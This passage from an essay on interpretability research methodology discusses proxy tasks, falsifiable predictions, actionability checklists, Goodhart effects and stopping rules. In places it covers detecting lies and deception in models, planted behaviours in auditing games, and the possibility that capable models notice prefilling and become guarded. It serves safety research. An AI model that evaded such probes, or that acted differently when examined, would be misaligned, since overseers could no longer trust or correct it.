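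DeepMind's team attributes this success to the researchers' good judgement and their early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. It doubts that most researchers can count on either. This explanation is plausible, but two successful projects are weak evidence for it or for Lindsey's approach, because nobody has published a list of the two-month explorations that failed. Both teams agree on the final check but disagree about how early a task should start to guide the work. The answer probably depends on how much is already known about the model.

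### Predictions as proxy tasks

If the aim is to understand something, DeepMind's team accepts a falsifiable prediction about the model's behaviour as the proxy task, even though it is not an application.

In one project that the team supervised, researchers studied what models learn when developers train them to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model with its base model by measuring how differently the two predicted each token of the reasoning model's text. The large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back to correct a mistake. When the researchers wrote "Wait" themselves and let the base model continue, it was fairly good at correcting itself. They concluded that the base model already had this skill but had not learned when to use it.

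If this explanation was right, the base model should do much better with help on timing alone. To test this, the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack, which they triggered by steering. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The hybrid has little practical use, but it tested the explanation, and people can understand the result without knowing about features or circuits.

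A prediction is a good test of an explanation only if it would probably fail when the explanation is wrong. Suppose a correct explanation always gives a true prediction. If a wrong one would also give a true prediction half the time, success only doubles the odds that the explanation is right, whereas if it would do so one time in 20, success multiplies the odds by 20. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted from a small model's circuit that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. This prediction was valuable because few people would have guessed that mistake.

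Predictions also differ in how much they can support. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if a probe can predict from the activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is readable at that layer, but the model may not use that information. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal or that their change will work against a new jailbreak. Claims about what would have made the model refuse one particular request need even stronger evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had shown. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

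Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly want interpretability to produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Researchers could then use it to evaluate models, by detecting faulty mechanisms behind correct answers or anticipating failures that no test has triggered yet. This would be more ambitious than most uses researchers have tried.

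### Whether anyone can act on the result

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that the people using those insights would not otherwise have made.

That last condition is hard to meet. Anthropic's decision to withhold some test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 would not meet it, because the model's written replies were enough to justify the decision. The explanations that led researchers to the faulty translations in Opus 4.6's training data probably do meet it, although someone might have found the fault another way. The definition is also hard to apply, because in most cases nobody knows what people would have done without the tool.

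Orgad and colleagues treat actionability as a matter of degree along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action. A vague remark that the work could help safety is at the low end, and full instructions are at the high end. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps.

| | Little validation | Strong validation |
|---|---|---|
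| **Vague action** | Early work that describes parts of a language model as a store of keys and values | (Orgad and colleagues give no example) |
| **Concrete action** | Proposals for checking scientific models before people trust them | Methods that edit facts in a model, building on the key-value account |

The key-value example appears twice because later researchers turned a finding with no stated use into a working method. A paper's place in the table therefore describes what people can do with it now, not its future value. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work remains essential, so a low rating is not enough reason to reject a paper. But it does give readers reason to doubt a paper that promises practical benefits in its introduction and never mentions them again.

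One checklist for researchers has six parts. Researchers should define the problem they hope to solve, identify who would act on the findings, say what those people should do, take those actions themselves where possible, and use realistic models and data. They should also judge the results by practical standards: whether the method beats prompting or fine-tuning, works on other models, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives explanations that its audience can use.

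Much of this matches the DeepMind team's advice, but identifying the audience is a useful addition. A regulator needs a summary of a whole system, while an engineer needs to know which component to change, so a method can help one but not the other. The checklist also covers any practical benefit, whereas DeepMind's team cares mainly about the safety of future AI. However, the checklist has no time limit or rule for stopping, so it can improve a paper but gives a team little help in deciding whether to write another.

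Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a shorter checklist that asks, among other things, whether any experiment could refute the main claim, a question missing from many papers. They also suggest that researchers keep automated metrics but treat the usefulness of a property such as sparsity as a hypothesis, checking for each task whether methods with more of that property help people do it better. Without such a check, they argue, a metric can be mathematically precise but meaningless in practice. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on 90 SAEs, though without human users, and found that readability was a poor guide to usefulness for steering.

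### When researchers over-optimise a proxy

Any measure can become misleading once people optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a set of crude lies while missing every careful one.

The invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. A useless method passes the practical test 10% of the time. If its developers try 20 variants, and luck on each is independent, at least one of them will pass with a probability of

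$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

A useful method will almost certainly produce a passing variant too, so one success among 20 attempts raises the chance that the method is useful from 20% to only 22%. An improvement in reconstruction raised it by the same amount. With enough attempts, success on a practical task is no more informative than improvement on the technical metric it replaced.

The team proposes that researchers keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and change the proxy when it does. Sohybe Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the team's approach but says its main gap is that the team does not explain how researchers would notice the divergence, or who should check for it and when.

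One partial solution is to hold some tasks back for testing. If the developers choose their best variant on one task and then test it once on a new one, the selection doesn't weaken the new result as evidence. In the example, a success would raise the chance from 22% to about 63%. The new task should differ in important ways, including the models and kinds of lies it covers, and someone other than the developers should choose it. A check like this would strengthen the steering result from Sonnet 4.5, because the widely quoted 8% is the highest rate among 14 directions.

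Researchers can use reserved tasks to detect that a method has adapted to one test, but not that all the tests differ from the final goal in the same way, which is the harder part of Amer's question. If the goal concerns models that don't exist yet, researchers have nothing to compare the tests with. They could at least check whether the methods that did best on last year's models also did best on this year's. If the rankings change a lot from one generation to the next, researchers have little reason to expect today's ranking to last.

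### Whether understanding gets lost

A different worry is that practical tests measure the wrong thing. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much a method improves a chosen result. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but on the second scoreboard it competes with black-box methods that avoid this effort. The research that survives will be whatever outperformed those methods, whether or not anyone learned from it. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit to one scoreboard and say which one.

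DeepMind's team says its favourite example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, used model internals but was not really interpretability, because the main result was an application and not an explanation. A field that rewarded only results like this would gradually stop explaining models.

But the two ways of judging progress can be closer than Yogesh suggests. When the aim is to understand, researchers can use prediction as the task and compare predictions made with the tool to those people would make without it. For example, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had Claude predict the effects of prompt edits with and without interpretability tools, which measures understanding against a black-box baseline.

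DeepMind's team also applies different standards to different contributions. It expects people who propose a method to compare it with simpler ones. For explanations of a behaviour, it mainly wants a nontrivial prediction that is shown to come true, though it still sees some value in baselines. This should protect good explanatory work if reviewers and managers remember the distinction.

Yogesh's main example is the NLA, which may fail on both measures because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and because the description may be invented. The first criticism is fair, and it means an NLA does not explain a model's mechanism. The second matters less when researchers can reliably check a description, as they could with the language fault in Opus 4.6.

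### When today's tasks are misleading

Proxy tasks test methods on current models, but a method that is unnecessary today may be important later. A comment on the DeepMind team's account, *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, gives the example of prefilling (writing the start of a model's answer for it), which works partly because current models don't check for it. A more capable model might notice that it hadn't written those words and be more guarded. If so, researchers who had chosen prefilling over methods that read activations, based on tests with current models, would have chosen the wrong method.

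The commenter suggests training a model to recognise prefilling and repeating the comparison on it. More generally, they expect artificial models built to resemble future ones to be better proxies than the problems today's models happen to have. DeepMind's side replies that artificial models are acceptable for testing one specific expectation, but not for open-ended exploration, where researchers may only discover oddities of how someone built the model. The commenter largely agrees.

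Auditing games support the caution, since training that plants a behaviour can leave traces that make it unusually easy to find. An artificial model may be more like a future system in one respect and less like it in another. It seems best to use both kinds of test and look closely at any disagreement, which shows which assumption about future models matters.

DeepMind's team also suggests simulating a future in which people can't follow what a model writes. Researchers would be forbidden to read the model's outputs and could show them only to a weaker model. A method that looked redundant when researchers could read the model's written reasoning might then be the best available.

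For some goals, no current task is a good enough proxy for progress. The team gives the example of detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. It considers this problem extremely important but would usually wait to work on it until such models exist, because nobody knows what they will look like. Another commenter would allow research to continue without a proxy if the researchers can explain why a proxy is hard to find and why they expect the work to be useful anyway.

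### Deciding whether to continue, redirect or stop

None of these groups gives a complete rule for ending a programme, but their advice combines into a workable procedure.

1. Before starting, the team writes down the final goal, the proxy task, its estimate of the chance of success, and the result that would count as failure. It also says whether it is offering a method or an explanation. A team without a proxy explains why there isn't one and chooses a technical metric with a serious baseline, as ARC did when it tried to beat random sampling.
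2. It spends a few days on the simplest methods. If one of them meets the need, the team uses it and looks for a harder problem.
3. It works on its own method for a fixed period and counts how many variants it tries. Someone outside the project takes part in the review at the end.
4. After a success, it tests the chosen variant once on a new task that the developers did not select. If the result holds up, the team continues. If it doesn't, the team treats the first success as luck.
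5. After a failure, it looks for the cause before running more tests of the same kind. If no method can do the task, the task may be at fault. If simpler methods succeed, the team asks whether something about the task favoured them, such as a concept that everyone could name in advance.
6. If the failures share a cause that would not affect another plausible use, the team redirects its work to that use and sets a new limit. If the method has failed on two or three tasks that differ in this respect, the team stops. A very large possible benefit can justify continuing at a 2% chance, but the team should then compare the project with other long shots, not with doing nothing.
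7. When it stops, it records what would make the question worth reopening, such as models that no longer write out their reasoning, or a cheaper version of the method.

Given the results available in early 2025, a team working on SAEs that followed this procedure would have shifted from work on known concepts to discovery. It would then have tested SAEs against black-box tools, with a fixed time limit, on a behaviour that nobody had planted.
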